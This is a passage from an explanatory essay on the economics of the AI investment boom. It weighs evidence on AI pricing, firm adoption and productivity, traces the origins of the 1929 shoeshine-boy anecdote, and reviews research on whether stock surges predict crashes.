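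The other main reply is that as the cost of getting a task done with AI falls, customers find more tasks worth doing. Amazon's figures for Bedrock, the service through which its cloud customers use AI models, support this. The number of tokens Bedrock processed grew nearly 17-fold in a year, while spending on it by large US companies grew nearly sevenfold. These figures cover different groups of customers, so their ratio is not a reliable measure of the change in price, but together they suggest that prices per token fell a lot and customers still spent much more. Such elastic demand counts against the version of the Bank for International Settlements model in which investment is three times too high. However, the models also improved during the year, and customers would have bought more of them even at the old price, so the figures don't isolate the effect of falling prices.

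Efficiency gains also mean that chip owners need more usage to keep their chips busy. Amazon says that its software for running AI agents makes tasks 32% cheaper with the same models because it uses fewer tokens. If the saving in compute is about as large, customers have to run nearly 50% more tasks to keep the same chips busy. Similarly, a company that halves its price has to sell twice as much to earn the same revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic have both cut prices on some of their models, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*. Neither consumers nor businesses increased their spending at OpenAI in October and November as much as the company had expected. Two months is a short time, and Anthropic's last reported quarterly sales were still up nearly 50% on the previous quarter. But the required sales in the five-year case assume that revenue more than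 doubles, and a company that sells more at lower prices can miss that target even when its data centres are full.

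## What firms and the economy have gained from AI so far

When OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices, their customers gain what the sellers give up. AI can therefore be very useful while the companies that sell it lose money. Suppose a firm pays $20 a month for a chatbot that saves an employee $100 worth of time each month, and answering the employee's questions costs the AI company $25. The firm gains $80 and the AI company loses $5.

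Airlines show that a useful service can make little money for the companies that provide it. In 1999 the investor Warren Buffett calculated that all US airline companies combined had made no money by 1992, though he added that things had improved since. Planes are expensive, empty seats earn nothing, and one airline's seat is much like another's, so airlines kept cutting fares and passengers got most of the benefit. Data centres are also expensive and earn nothing when idle. If customers come to see AI models as interchangeable too, the models' owners could also make little money.

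The value users get from AI still matters to investors, because customers will not keep paying more for a product than it is worth to them. According to The Next Web's *McKinsey's new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* (2026), spending on data centres makes sense only if the companies that rent them become more productive.

### How many firms use AI

Estimates of the share of firms using AI range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten. The low figure comes from a US Census Bureau survey of businesses of all sizes. Goldman Sachs economists used that survey to put the share of US establishments with AI at 25% on 1 December, up 0.4 percentage points, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). The Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so older figures are not comparable.

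Surveys of executives report much higher rates of AI use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of firms in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia use AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports 86% among 2,473 small-business owners who had attended a Goldman Sachs training programme. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), from the consultancy McKinsey, reports nearly 90%, but more than a third of its respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, and an organisation counts as using AI even if only one marketing team uses a chatbot.

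How much firms and workers use AI matters more, and so far they use it lightly. Only 15% of the Goldman owners had fully built AI into their core operations. In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 32% used it a few times a week and 16% daily, according to Gallup (2026). The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Even if each of those hours saved them another hour, they would save less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

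### The 95% figure

The best-known evidence that most companies gain little from AI is *The GenAI Divide*, published in August 2025 by MIT's NANDA project. In a Fortune article about it, Estrada (2025) wrote that about 5% of AI pilot programmes rapidly increase revenue and the rest have little or no measurable effect on profit. The figure spread worldwide and contributed to a fall in technology shares.

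The report itself has a different result, according to Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who went through it in detail. The result concerns custom AI tools that a company builds or buys for one particular task. Of the organisations in the sample, 60% had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into use successfully. Success meant a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months, so a tool that broke even or would pay off in its second year counted as a failure.

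The other 95% therefore includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. Of the companies that did run one, one in four succeeded. Wiblin prefers that figure, but it overstates AI's success a bit, because some companies probably looked at the tools and decided they weren't worth trying. If those count as failures, the success rate is 5 out of 60, or about 8%.

None of these percentages is precise. Fortune gave the sample as 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, but the report describes 52 interviews and 153 survey responses. Wiblin thinks the 5% comes from the interviews alone, which would make it two or three companies. Three successes in 52 would give a standard 95% confidence interval of 2% to 16% if the sample were random, which it was not. LeadDev's *If 95% of generative AI pilots fail, what's going wrong?* (2025) reports that Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school,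 complained that the figure appears in one sentence with no explanation of how the researchers reached it. All four researchers worked on AI agent systems, which the report recommends as the remedy, and they did not disclose this as a conflict of interest.

Staff at more than 90% of the companies regularly used general chatbots. The researchers gave this little weight because chatbots raised individual productivity rather than profit. Wiblin objects that a competent manager should be able to turn faster staff into more profit. He is right in principle, but profit rises only if the firm sells more or employs fewer people. The firm gains nothing if employees use the time they save on one report to make the next one longer.

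In the same summer, Wharton (2025) surveyed about 800 people in US businesses online for 15 minutes each. As Romero (2025) points out in *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies*, the survey's headline finding was that 75% of enterprises already had a positive return. The two results don't really conflict, because one counts large effects from custom tools within six months and the other records whether business leaders think their own spending is paying off. Those leaders have some reason to say yes.

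### Better surveys, small effects

Yotzov and colleagues have by far the best sample. Between November 2025 and January 2026, central banks in three countries and Macquarie University in Australia asked nearly 6,000 senior executives the same questions. In the US and Britain, staff had confirmed the executives' identities by telephone, and nobody paid the executives to take part, which removes the incentive for impostors. 89% said AI had made no difference to sales per employee at their firm over the previous three years, and more than 90% said the same of employment.

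That leaves about one in ten firms reporting some effect, which is enough to put the average above zero. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives and found gains in labour productivity that varied between sectors. If a tenth of firms had gained 5% and the rest nothing, the average gain would be 0.5% and both surveys would be right.

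McKinsey's more recent survey, from May and June 2026, had 1,719 respondents at all levels. Only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as a year earlier. McKinsey classed 6% as high performers, meaning that they credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and described its value as significant. That share was also flat, although the proportion of organisations scaling AI across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44% over the same year. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it had no commercial reason to play down the benefits.

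Yet 80% of the same respondents said that AI had made them personally more productive. Gallup found that 65% of employees in organisations that had introduced AI thought it had helped their productivity, and 17% of them called the effect "extremely positive". Either individuals' gains are real but don't show up in the accounts, or people overestimate them.

### Experiments on programmers

There is good evidence that people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought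 it had cut it by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

The trial covered a few experts on code they knew very well, using tools from early 2025. METR (2026) began a second one in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, and got different results:

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
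| Late 2025, 10 of the original programmers | –18% | –38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new programmers | –4% | –15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One said he avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put more people off.

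This kind of selection can hide a large effect. If AI saves 4% of the time on seven of ten equally long tasks and 90% on the other three, and the programmer withholds those three, the experiment will measure a saving of 4% when the true average is about 30%. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound for this reason, and that programmers were likely faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before. But nobody knows by how much, and the refusals are evidence only of what programmers believe.

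Outside programming, some experiments have found clear gains. Yotzov and colleagues cite a study of customer-support agents at a large software company, where productivity rose considerably, and a randomised trial in which ChatGPT helped people with writing assignments. Unlike much office work, support calls and short pieces of writing are separate tasks that someone can time and grade.

### Gains at the AI companies

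The largest reported gains come from the companies that build the models. Anthropic stated in the filing for its share sale that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company's staff contributed in September 2026, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. For comparison, METR put the share of code changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing software, that Claude Code had written at about 4% early in the year. (Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. Programmers also use other tools, so AI's total share would be higher.)

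METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is a much better measure of what the company gets from its AI than the 45-fold increase in code. A doubling is still a very large gain for a single technology in a year or so. Both numbers can be true because writing code is only part of an engineer's job. If coding took half of an engineer's week and AI reduced that time to nothing, the engineer could finish twice as much work, however much code the AI wrote.

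The result is hard to repeat elsewhere. Anthropic's engineers know the models better than anyone, can use them before release, and can ask colleagues to fix weaknesses. Software is also what the company makes, whereas a retailer whose programmers account for 3% of its wage bill would cut that bill by only 3% even if an AI did all of their work for free. Code is also easy to check automatically, unlike a store manager's choice of stock.

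Some of the gain reaches ordinary companies. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one piece of software because it could build its own with coding agents. This saves these organisations money, but software vendors lose the sales, so adding up the benefits that adopters report overstates the gain to the economy.

### Output per hour and the building boom

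An economy-wide gain should show up in labour productivity, the amount produced per hour worked. In US businesses outside farming, it rose 2.2% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, with output up 2.5% and hours up 0.2% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity up 2.2 percent from second quarter 2025 to second quarter 2026*, 2026). The bureau's next release put growth in the year to the third quarter at 2.1%. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put average growth for the current business cycle at 2.2% a year, so the latest figures are about average.

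These figures do not rule out a small effect from AI. The March average was revised from 2.0%, mostly because the bureau had lowered its estimate of hours worked, and an early gain from AI might be no bigger than that correction. A large effect would be easier to detect. Yotzov and colleagues cite a 2023 forecast by Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years. If it were already doing so, everything else would be contributing only about 0.6 points, which seems unlikely. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates a much smaller effect, with AI raising productivity by at most 0.66% over a decade, on a measure that also takes account of capital.

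Total economic growth is a worse guide, because building a data centre adds to it whether or not anyone uses the AI inside. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was only 4% of US output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. That figure includes ordinary computers and software and takes no account of imports, although it is often quoted as the share due to AI. If a company spends $100 on servers and $70 of that goes to factories in Taiwan, investment rises by $100, imports rise by $70, and US output rises by only $30. Data centres therefore contributed a good deal less than 92% of growth, and what they did contribute came from building them, not from using AI. They have also added jobs through construction, with Goldman Sachs estimating 319,000 more US construction jobs than the industry's trend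 since 2022.

### Late or missing?

Optimists explain the weak numbers by arguing that a firm has to reorganise its work to benefit from a general-purpose technology, which costs money before it brings gains. Suppose a firm with 100 employees takes ten of them off their normal jobs for a year to redesign how it handles orders. Output falls by about 10% but the wage bill stays the same, so productivity falls. The redesign is a valuable asset, but statisticians mostly don't count it as output. When the ten return, the 100 employees together produce 20% more than before. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve because, on a chart, productivity dips and then climbs past its starting point.

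Electricity is the usual precedent for slow gains from a new technology. Factory owners in the 1890s gained little from replacing the steam engine with an electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The large gains came in the 1920s, after they had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) has a chapter on crossing a "valley of death" between introducing AI and getting a return.

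At first, a delayed benefit looks the same as no benefit, so the J-curve can be used to explain away any bad result. To be testable, it has to predict something that would not happen if AI brought no benefit.

One prediction is that firms which reorganise will do better. Nearly three quarters of McKinsey's 92 high performers had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the 1,429 other respondents. So about 16% of respondents whose organisations had redesigned their workflows were high performers, against about 2% of the rest. Woerner, Sebastian and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Grow Enterprise AI Maturity for Bottom-Line Impact* that companies in the first two of four stages of AI use performed below their industry's average, while those in the last two performed well above it.

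This pattern fits a J-curve, but it would also appear if well-run firms were quicker to adopt AI. Yotzov and colleagues found that firms that were already more productive were more likely to use it. In McKinsey's survey, 84% of the firms that reorganised were not high performers, so reorganising is far from a guarantee of high performance.

The gains should also spread over time, but the shares of firms reporting any profit and large profits from AI were both flat from 2025 to 2026. One year is short, though, and most firms have not yet begun the reorganisation that is supposed to produce the gains. The consultancy Accenture finds that changes to companies' processes are "lagging behind" their use of AI, according to ITPro. A firm that has bought chatbots and changed nothing else hasn't made the investment that the J-curve depends on.

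Some of the delay may simply be because the products weren't good enough. The pilots in the MIT report ran on models from 2024, and the three years that Yotzov and colleagues asked about began around the launch of ChatGPT. Agents that can do a day's work are much newer. Product quality explains McKinsey's flat result less well, because by May 2026 such agents were on sale and 40% of the large organisations in its survey were scaling agents in at least one function.

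To establish whether AI's productivity gains are delayed or absent, researchers would have to follow the same firms for several years, ideally with the date of each firm's reorganisation chosen at random. Without such a study, one test is the forecast of executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues, who expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% on average over three years. The American executives expect 2.25%, or about 0.75% a year. If US productivity growth is still near 2.1% at the end of 2028, with AI in use at most firms, the case for a lag will be much weaker. Such forecasts already warrant some caution, because 32% of McKinsey's respondents in 2025 expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, and in 2026 only 14% reported that it had.

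Even if the executives are right, the gain would be about $700 billion a year, or 2.25% of a US economy that produces a little over $30 trillion. Covering the data centres that the four biggest builders are paying for in 2026 alone would take AI sales of roughly $390 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years. Consumers and firms in other countries will pay some of that, but American businesses would still have to pay AI sellers a large share of their gain.

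This lag is dangerous for investors because AI chips lose their value quickly. Factories took about thirty years to get the most out of electricity, but a chip may be worth renting for only three to six years. If firms need until the mid-2030s to reorganise around AI, the technology will still have been worth adopting, but most of the chips bought in 2026 will no longer be worth renting by then.

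## The shoeshine boy story and the reasoning behind it

Company accounts don't show how long investors will wait for AI to become profitable, but some people think they can judge this by watching who is buying shares. They often cite Joseph P. Kennedy, the father of President John F. Kennedy. He was a stock market speculator who became the first chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 1934. In the usual version of the story, he sold his shares before the 1929 crash because a shoeshine boy gave him stock tips.

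### Where the story comes from

Barry Popik, who traces the origins of sayings, found no account of this story from 1929. The earliest version he collected is in William Duncliffe's 1965 biography of Kennedy, but the story appeared earlier in *Joseph P. Kennedy*, a profile for Fortune magazine (Whalen, 1963). According to Whalen, Kennedy liked to recall, years later, that in the summer of 1929 he had to elbow his way into brokers' offices and that a shoeshine boy predicted which way prices would go that day. Kennedy decided that a market a shoeshine boy could predict was no place for him.

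Duncliffe gives the story in Kennedy's own words. The boy did not know who his customer was and was not looking for a market tip. While polishing Kennedy's shoes, he told him which stocks would rise that day. Kennedy left thinking that when a shoeshine boy knows as much as he does about the market, "and is entirely correct", something is wrong with either Kennedy or the market. In Edward Robb Ellis's 1970 history of the Depression, Kennedy is amused until trading closes at 3 p.m. and he finds that the boy was right.

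The three accounts are probably not independent. Like Whalen, Duncliffe has Kennedy elbowing his way into brokers' offices, and Ellis writes that the boy "called the turn", so both may have copied Whalen or used the same older source. A stroke in December 1961 had left Kennedy unable to speak, so Duncliffe's long quotation must come from an earlier interview or from someone's memory. The story seems to rest entirely on an anecdote Kennedy told about himself.

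It is also doubtful that the boy made Kennedy sell. Whalen writes that Kennedy began quietly selling his holdings in 1928, at least several months before the shoeshine, so the boy at most confirmed a decision that Kennedy had already begun to carry out. *How Joseph Kennedy Made His Fortune* (Roos, 2019) draws on the biographer David Nasaw, who had full access to Kennedy's financial records, and doesn't mention a shoeshine boy. It says that Kennedy saw signs that shares were wildly overvalued, sold most of his before the crash and then bet on falling prices.

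Selling in 1928 looked like a mistake for a long time. Share prices nearly doubled in the eighteen months from March 1928, according to the SEC Historical Society. The Dow Jones index then fell from a peak of 381 in September 1929 to 199 in mid-November, which left an investor who had held on throughout with roughly what he started with. An early sale looked brilliant only after the index had fallen much further, to 41 in July 1932.

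Bernard Baruch, a speculator who later advised several presidents, told a similar story about 1929. Fortune's *When the Shoeshine Boys Talk Stocks It Was a Great Sell Signal* (1996) quotes him recalling that taxi drivers told him what to buy, a shoeshine boy summarised the financial news, and an old beggar outside his office gave him tips. His cook had a brokerage account, and the crash wiped out her paper profits. Fortune does not name the book it quotes, which is probably Baruch's memoir *My Own Story* or its 1960 sequel, *The Public Years*. *My Own Story* has a shorter passage with some of the same characters, warning that when beggars, shoeshine boys, barbers and beauticians can tell you how to get rich, you should remember that nobody gets something for nothing (quoted in Novel Investor's *Baruch*). *My Own Story* came out in August 1957 (Kirkus Reviews, 1957), so Baruch's printed warning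 about shoeshine boys predates the earliest known version about Kennedy by more than five years.

Baruch wrote that he cut short a trip to Scotland in 1929, sailed home and sold everything. American Heritage's *Financier* (2025) calls this a fable and says that he lost heavily in the crash. His biographer James Grant concluded that he "was not the Baruch of legend", as Kirkus Reviews (1983) reports. On 15 November 1929 he cabled Winston Churchill, "Financial storm definitely passed", according to The New York Review of Books. The Dow then lost nearly 80% of its remaining value. Baruch may not have sold at all, and the story's other famous witness had started selling before he met the boy.

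### Why the boy was right

In all three early versions, Kennedy worries because the boy's predictions are correct. Kennedy made his living by knowing more than other people, and he worried that he had no advantage in a market where a shoeshine boy knew as much as he did, not that the market was running out of buyers.

Later versions leave this out. By 25 October 1987, six days after another crash, the San Jose Mercury News was quoting only the rule to get out when the shoeshine boy starts offering tips. In 1995 another newspaper summarised the version told by Marc Faber, an investment analyst in Hong Kong, who watched for nightclub hostesses giving advice on shares. The argument was that if people so far from the market think they know the hot tips, "who else is left to buy?" Listeners now tend to take the story to be about a fool whose tips were worthless.

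A real shoeshine boy might have been right for ordinary reasons. Baruch pointed out that in a rising market anyone's tips will seem good for a while. A boy on Wall Street, despite his low income, was also better placed than most people to hear useful information. A family history published by the University of Alabama describes an immigrant named Giuseppe who became a bootblack in about 1917, chose to work in the financial district, and invested on tips he picked up from traders as he shined their shoes.

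Some of the tips came from pools that traders formed to push up the price of a share. In Whalen's example, a pool takes options on 100,000 shares at $20 and trades the shares back and forth until outsiders notice and buy. It then sells to them at $30, $50 or more. At an average of $40, it would make $2 million before costs. *The Great Crash 1929* (Galbraith, 1955) reports that by the end of the summer of 1929, brokers were writing to customers that a particular share would be "taken in hand" at 2 p.m. One newspaper columnist received about $19,000 from a market operator whose shares he praised. A shoeshine boy who repeated such tips could easily be right about that afternoon's price, because the manipulators' plans had leaked.

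### How many people were in the market

Frederick Lewis Allen's *Only Yesterday* (1931) already told similar stories about a chauffeur who listened for news of Bethlehem Steel, a window-cleaner who watched share prices, and a valet who made nearly a quarter of a million dollars. Galbraith quotes the passage with pleasure, then warns that the idea that everyone was in the market is a cliché. His figures come from *Stock Exchange Practices* (1934), a report by the Senate Committee on Banking and Currency, which asked the member firms of 29 exchanges how many customers they had in 1929. Some of those customers bought on margin, paying part of the price and borrowing the rest from the broker.

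| Brokers' customers, 1929 | Number | Share of about 120 million Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Paid in full | 949,470 | 0.8% |
| Bought on margin | 599,237 | 0.5% |
| Total | 1,548,707 | 1.3% |

This count can miss people who held shares for years without using a broker, and it includes a few large traders more than once. The Los Angeles Times' *Stock Market Bubble Burst and a Grim Era Began* estimates that one American in 50, or about 2.4 million people, played the market in 1929. By either figure, about 98% of Americans did not play the market.

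The number of margin buyers did not surge late in the boom either. Between December 1928 and July 1929, accounts with money owing to a broker rose by 51,592, or 16%. Margin buyers were few, but they borrowed heavily. Brokers' loans reached $8.5 billion in October 1929, about $14,000 for each margin customer, although brokers also borrowed for their own trading. Galbraith was struck by how central the market had become to American culture by 1929 when so few people took part. Kennedy's story about the shoeshine boy is good evidence of that cultural importance, but it does little to show that the supply of buyers was nearly exhausted.

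### The argument as premises

Someone who uses the story as a signal to sell has to believe four things:

1. Prices keep rising only while new buyers keep arriving.
2. Novices are the last to arrive.
3. An observer can tell when they have arrived.
4. Little time then remains before prices fall.

The Florida land boom of the 1920s best supports the claim about new buyers. People paid 10% down for building lots they never meant to live on. Charles Ponzi sold some lots as "near Jacksonville" that were about 65 miles west of it. Such land earned nothing, so an owner could profit only by finding another buyer. In the spring of 1926, new buyers began to grow scarce. Bank clearings in Miami, a rough measure of the money changing hands, fell from $1,067 million in 1925 to $143 million in 1928.

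Shares in a profitable company are different, because the owner can also earn from dividends. Their price can also rise without new investors. If a company announces overnight that its profits have doubled, two existing shareholders may trade the next morning at a much higher price, which raises the value of everyone else's shares. Existing owners can also push the price up by buying more shares with borrowed money. If they can borrow 90% of the price, $1,000 of savings buys $10,000 of shares.

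It's not clear that the market ran out of buyers in 1929. Harold Bierman of Cornell University says economists have not agreed on what caused the crash. He emphasises the efforts of important people and the press to stop speculators, and the borrowing that had pushed up the shares of public utilities. The Senate Committee on Banking and Currency emphasised lenders. After the market broke on 24 October, brokers' loans fell by $3 billion in ten days. Companies that had been lending to brokers suddenly withdrew their money, which forced borrowers to sell, and an observer counting only new buyers would have missed this.

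There is some support for the idea that novices are the last to buy before a crash. Financial History (2019) reports that the New York Stock Exchange began an aggressive publicity campaign to attract new investors in 1928, as the market approached its peak. But nobody can tell which novices are the last until prices have fallen. By 1999 half of American households had money in the market, compared with 2% of people seventy years earlier. Newcomers therefore kept arriving for decades, and most waves of them did not end in a crash like that of 1929.

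It is also hard to notice a rise in the number of novices through chance conversations. If 1.3% of the strangers someone met in 1929 were brokers' customers, and he talked to ten strangers a day, he would have met about 47 customers that year. Unless he kept count, he could not know whether that was more than the year before. The result also depends on where he looks. When Fortune sent reporters to ask strangers for stock tips in 1996, a carpenter in Manhattan listed seven companies whose shares he owned, and the staff of a shoe repair shop replied, "We've got socks, not stocks." On the pier at Key West, Florida, hardly anyone had a tip.

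The reporters jokingly concluded that the market would keep rising, and it did not peak until 2000. Someone who took the carpenter as a serious warning could have sold four years too early. People can also dismiss the sign shortly before a crash. In February 1987 the Washington Post mentioned Kennedy's shoeshine boy in an article about bullish small investors, but doubted that historians would compare that year to the frenzy of the late 1920s. The Dow lost more than a fifth of its value on 19 October that year.

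The shoeshine boy story does not indicate how soon a crash will come. Galbraith writes that the boom seemed to have ended early in 1928, again in June and December, and again in February and March 1929, and that the New York Times happily reported the return to reality on several of these occasions. Each time, prices took off again. The forecaster Roger Babson warned on 5 September 1929 that "sooner or later a crash is coming". He had made many such predictions before, but this one became famous because of the October crash. People who sold after hearing a shoeshine boy's tips and then watched prices double had little reason to tell the story, so the surviving anecdotes cannot show how long it usually takes for a crash to follow.

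### Outsiders arriving and insiders leaving

Kennedy's story has two possible signals, the boy getting into the market and Kennedy getting out. People use it as an example of both, often without noticing the difference.

Sometimes outsiders' enthusiasm gives insiders their chance to sell. In 1933 Kennedy joined a pool in the shares of Libbey-Owens-Ford, a company that made plate glass. Prohibition was about to end, and the public wrongly believed that the company made whiskey bottles. The pool made $395,000 in four months, of which Kennedy received $60,800 without investing any money.

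But newcomers can also buy from other newcomers, or buy new shares from a company that spends the money on factories. And insiders often sell for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects. A founder with nearly all her wealth in one company would be sensible to sell some shares even if she expected them to rise.

The two signals also require different evidence. A founder may know that orders are slowing, so her sales of shares can be evidence about the business. A novice's purchase mostly shows that enthusiasm has spread. Anyone can see enthusiasm, but Kennedy sold quietly in 1928, so outsiders had nothing to notice. Directors of US companies must now disclose trades in their own company's shares, but outsiders still have to guess the reasons. Observers who look for signs other than share sales can guess badly, as Piekniewski did with Andrew Ng's tweets.

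### Two taxi drivers

The shoeshine boy reasoning does not apply to a taxi driver who praises a chatbot, even though he sounds like the drivers who gave Baruch stock tips. He uses a service, paid or free, and owns nothing that he hopes to sell at a higher price, so he can stop using the chatbot without selling any shares. The builders of data centres also need millions of users like him to earn their money back.

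The reasoning does apply to a taxi driver who borrows to buy shares in chip makers. Suppose he has $10,000 in savings, borrows another $10,000 from his broker and buys $20,000 of shares. The broker requires his stake, the value of the shares minus the debt, to stay at or above 25% of that value. If the shares fall by a third, they are worth about $13,300 and his stake is about $3,300, which is right at the limit. If they fall any further, he must find more cash or sell, and selling pushes the price down for other borrowers. In 1929, buyers could put down as little as 10%, and for those who did, a 10% fall wiped out their whole stake.

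A driver whose pension fund holds chip shares falls between these two. A crash would make him poorer, but he did not choose the shares, may not know he owns them, and has no broker who can force him to sell. Counting him as a novice speculator would make today's market look far more crowded with novices than the 1929 market, mostly because many more people now have pensions invested in shares.

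## How well such signs have predicted crashes

Kennedy's story comes from one boom that ended in a crash. Economists have tallied what happened after many sharp rises in share prices and studied a few of the signs people look for today.

### What happened after past surges

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, divided American companies into 48 industries. Between 1928 and 2012 they found 40 cases in which an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the whole market by at least 100 percentage points. They counted a crash if the shares then fell by at least 40% from a peak within the next two years. Of the 40 surges, 21 ended in a crash. An industry picked at random, in a random month, had a 14% chance of a crash within two years.

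A surge therefore made a crash nearly four times as likely, and larger surges were more dangerous:

| Rise over two years, in total and relative to the market | Surges | Share that ended in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 168 | 20% |
| At least 75% | 77 | 36% |
| At least 100% | 40 | 53% |
| At least 125% | 21 | 76% |
| At least 150% | 15 | 80% |

This did not give investors an easy way to make money. Across all 40 surges, the shares returned 7% on average over the next year and nothing over two years, about the same as the market. Fama was right that a steep rise does not, on average, lead to unusually low returns. But 21 of the industries lost an average of 42% over two years, while the other 19 gained an average of 46%. Software shares, for example, had surged by August 1978 and returned another 128% over the next two years.

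The industries that crashed usually kept rising first. On average, their prices peaked six months after the surge met the test, after rising another 30%. Computer hardware met it in March 1999, gained 113% over the next 17 months, then fell by 68%. Someone who sold in March 1999 avoided the 32% loss from holding on for two years, but missed the chance to double their money in the meantime. Waiting for the fall to begin was also risky, because 17 of the 21 crashes included a single month in which the industry lost at least 20%.

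The 40 cases are also not all independent. Four of the crashes came from the boom of the late 1920s and four from the dot-com boom, so two episodes account for more than a third of the crashes. Greenwood and colleagues adjusted their statistics for this and repeated the exercise abroad, where they found 107 surges in 31 countries, 53 of which ended in a crash. That share is almost the same as in the United States, but crashes were more common abroad in general (24% in any two years), so a surge only doubled the risk.

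William Goetzmann, a finance professor at Yale, reached a more reassuring result for whole national markets. His *Bubble Investing* (2015) covered 42 markets between 1900 and 2014 and found that a crash was only slightly more likely after a boom than at other times. Of the markets that had doubled within three years, only about 10% gave back the gain. They were more likely to double again, according to NBER's *Market Bubbles*.

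Much of the disagreement comes from the definition of a crash. Suppose an index doubles from 100 to 200, rises to 300 and then falls to 180. Greenwood and colleagues would call this a crash because the index fell 40% from its peak. Goetzmann would not say the index had given back its gain, because 180 is still far above 100. A national market also spreads its risk over many industries, which makes a large fall less likely. Companies that depend on AI are closer to an industry than to a national market, though they now make up an unusually large part of the American market.

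Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, extended the industry study to 2024 and replicated it on data from 1871 to 1938. They still conclude that booms do not reliably predict crashes. They say booms predict volatility, which makes both large gains and large losses more likely, whereas Greenwood and colleagues had found that only the chance of a large loss rose.

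### How much one sign can add

A sign is useful only if it appears more often before crashes than at other times. Of the 40 American surges, 21 crashed. If taxi drivers had given stock tips in 80% of those 21 surges and in 50% of the other 19 (both percentages are invented), the tips would have appeared in 16.8 surges that crashed and 9.5 that did not. The probability of a crash would then be 64% (16.8 out of 26.3) when drivers gave tips and 31% when they did not, compared with about 53% for all 40 surges.

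Now suppose drivers gave stock tips in 80% of the surges that ended in a crash and 80% of those that didn't. The sign would appear in 16.8 crashes and 15.2 other surges, so the chance of a crash when it appeared would be 16.8 out of 32, or 53%. That is the same as the overall crash rate, so the sign would not help predict crashes even though it came before 80% of them.

The same calculation is shorter in odds:

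odds after the sign = odds before × (share of crashes with the sign ÷ share of other cases with the sign)

Before taking the sign into account, the odds of a crash are 21 to 19, or 1.105. In the first example, the sign is 80 ÷ 50 = 1.6 times as common in surges that crash as in those that do not, which raises the odds to 1.105 × 1.6 = 1.77, a probability of 64%. To reach 90%, the sign would have to be about 8 times as common. Even a sign that appeared before every crash would then have to be absent from about seven out of eight surges that did not crash, and few signs of popular excitement are that selective.

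The initial chance of a crash matters just as much. If there has been no surge and that chance is the usual 14%, the same sign raises it only to 21%.

People who expect a crash often list many signs, and several weak signs can add up to strong evidence if they are unrelated. Three unrelated signs with a ratio of 1.6 each would raise the probability from 53% to 82%. But rising prices can cause more television coverage, more new brokerage accounts and more talk in taxis all at once. Seeing all three then adds little to seeing one, and the probability stays not far above the 64% that one sign gives.

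### Prices, new shares and trading

Greenwood and colleagues compared the two groups of surges at the moment each one met the test:

| Feature | Surges that crashed | Surges that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that had recently gone public or issued many new shares | 34% | 22% |
| Change over a year in how volatile the shares were, ranked against other shares | up 9 points | down 3 points |
| Part of the two-year gain that came in the second year | 123 points | 91 points |
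| Price of the whole market relative to ten years of earnings | 25 | 19 |
| Trading volume, ranked against other shares | 67 | 70 |

Crashes were more likely when prices had accelerated, shares had become more volatile, companies were selling a lot of new stock, and newer firms' shares had risen more than those of older firms. Trading volume, which people often treat as a mark of mania, was high both before crashes and before further gains, so it did not help tell them apart. Among American industries, sales growth did not help either, so fast-growing revenue did not protect an industry from a crash.

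None of these features has a ratio close to 8. The gap in new shares between the groups is 12 points, but surges within each group differed by more than that, so many industries with heavy share issues did not crash.

Also, when researchers test eleven features, one may well look significant by chance. The usual correction is to require a t-statistic (the size of a difference compared with the noise) of about 3. The best of the American features, acceleration, reached 2.99. Taken together, the features differed too much between the groups for chance to be a likely explanation. In the foreign data, which had more cases, four features passed the stricter test individually, including acceleration and the price of the market relative to earnings. New share issues were a weaker sign abroad than in the United States.

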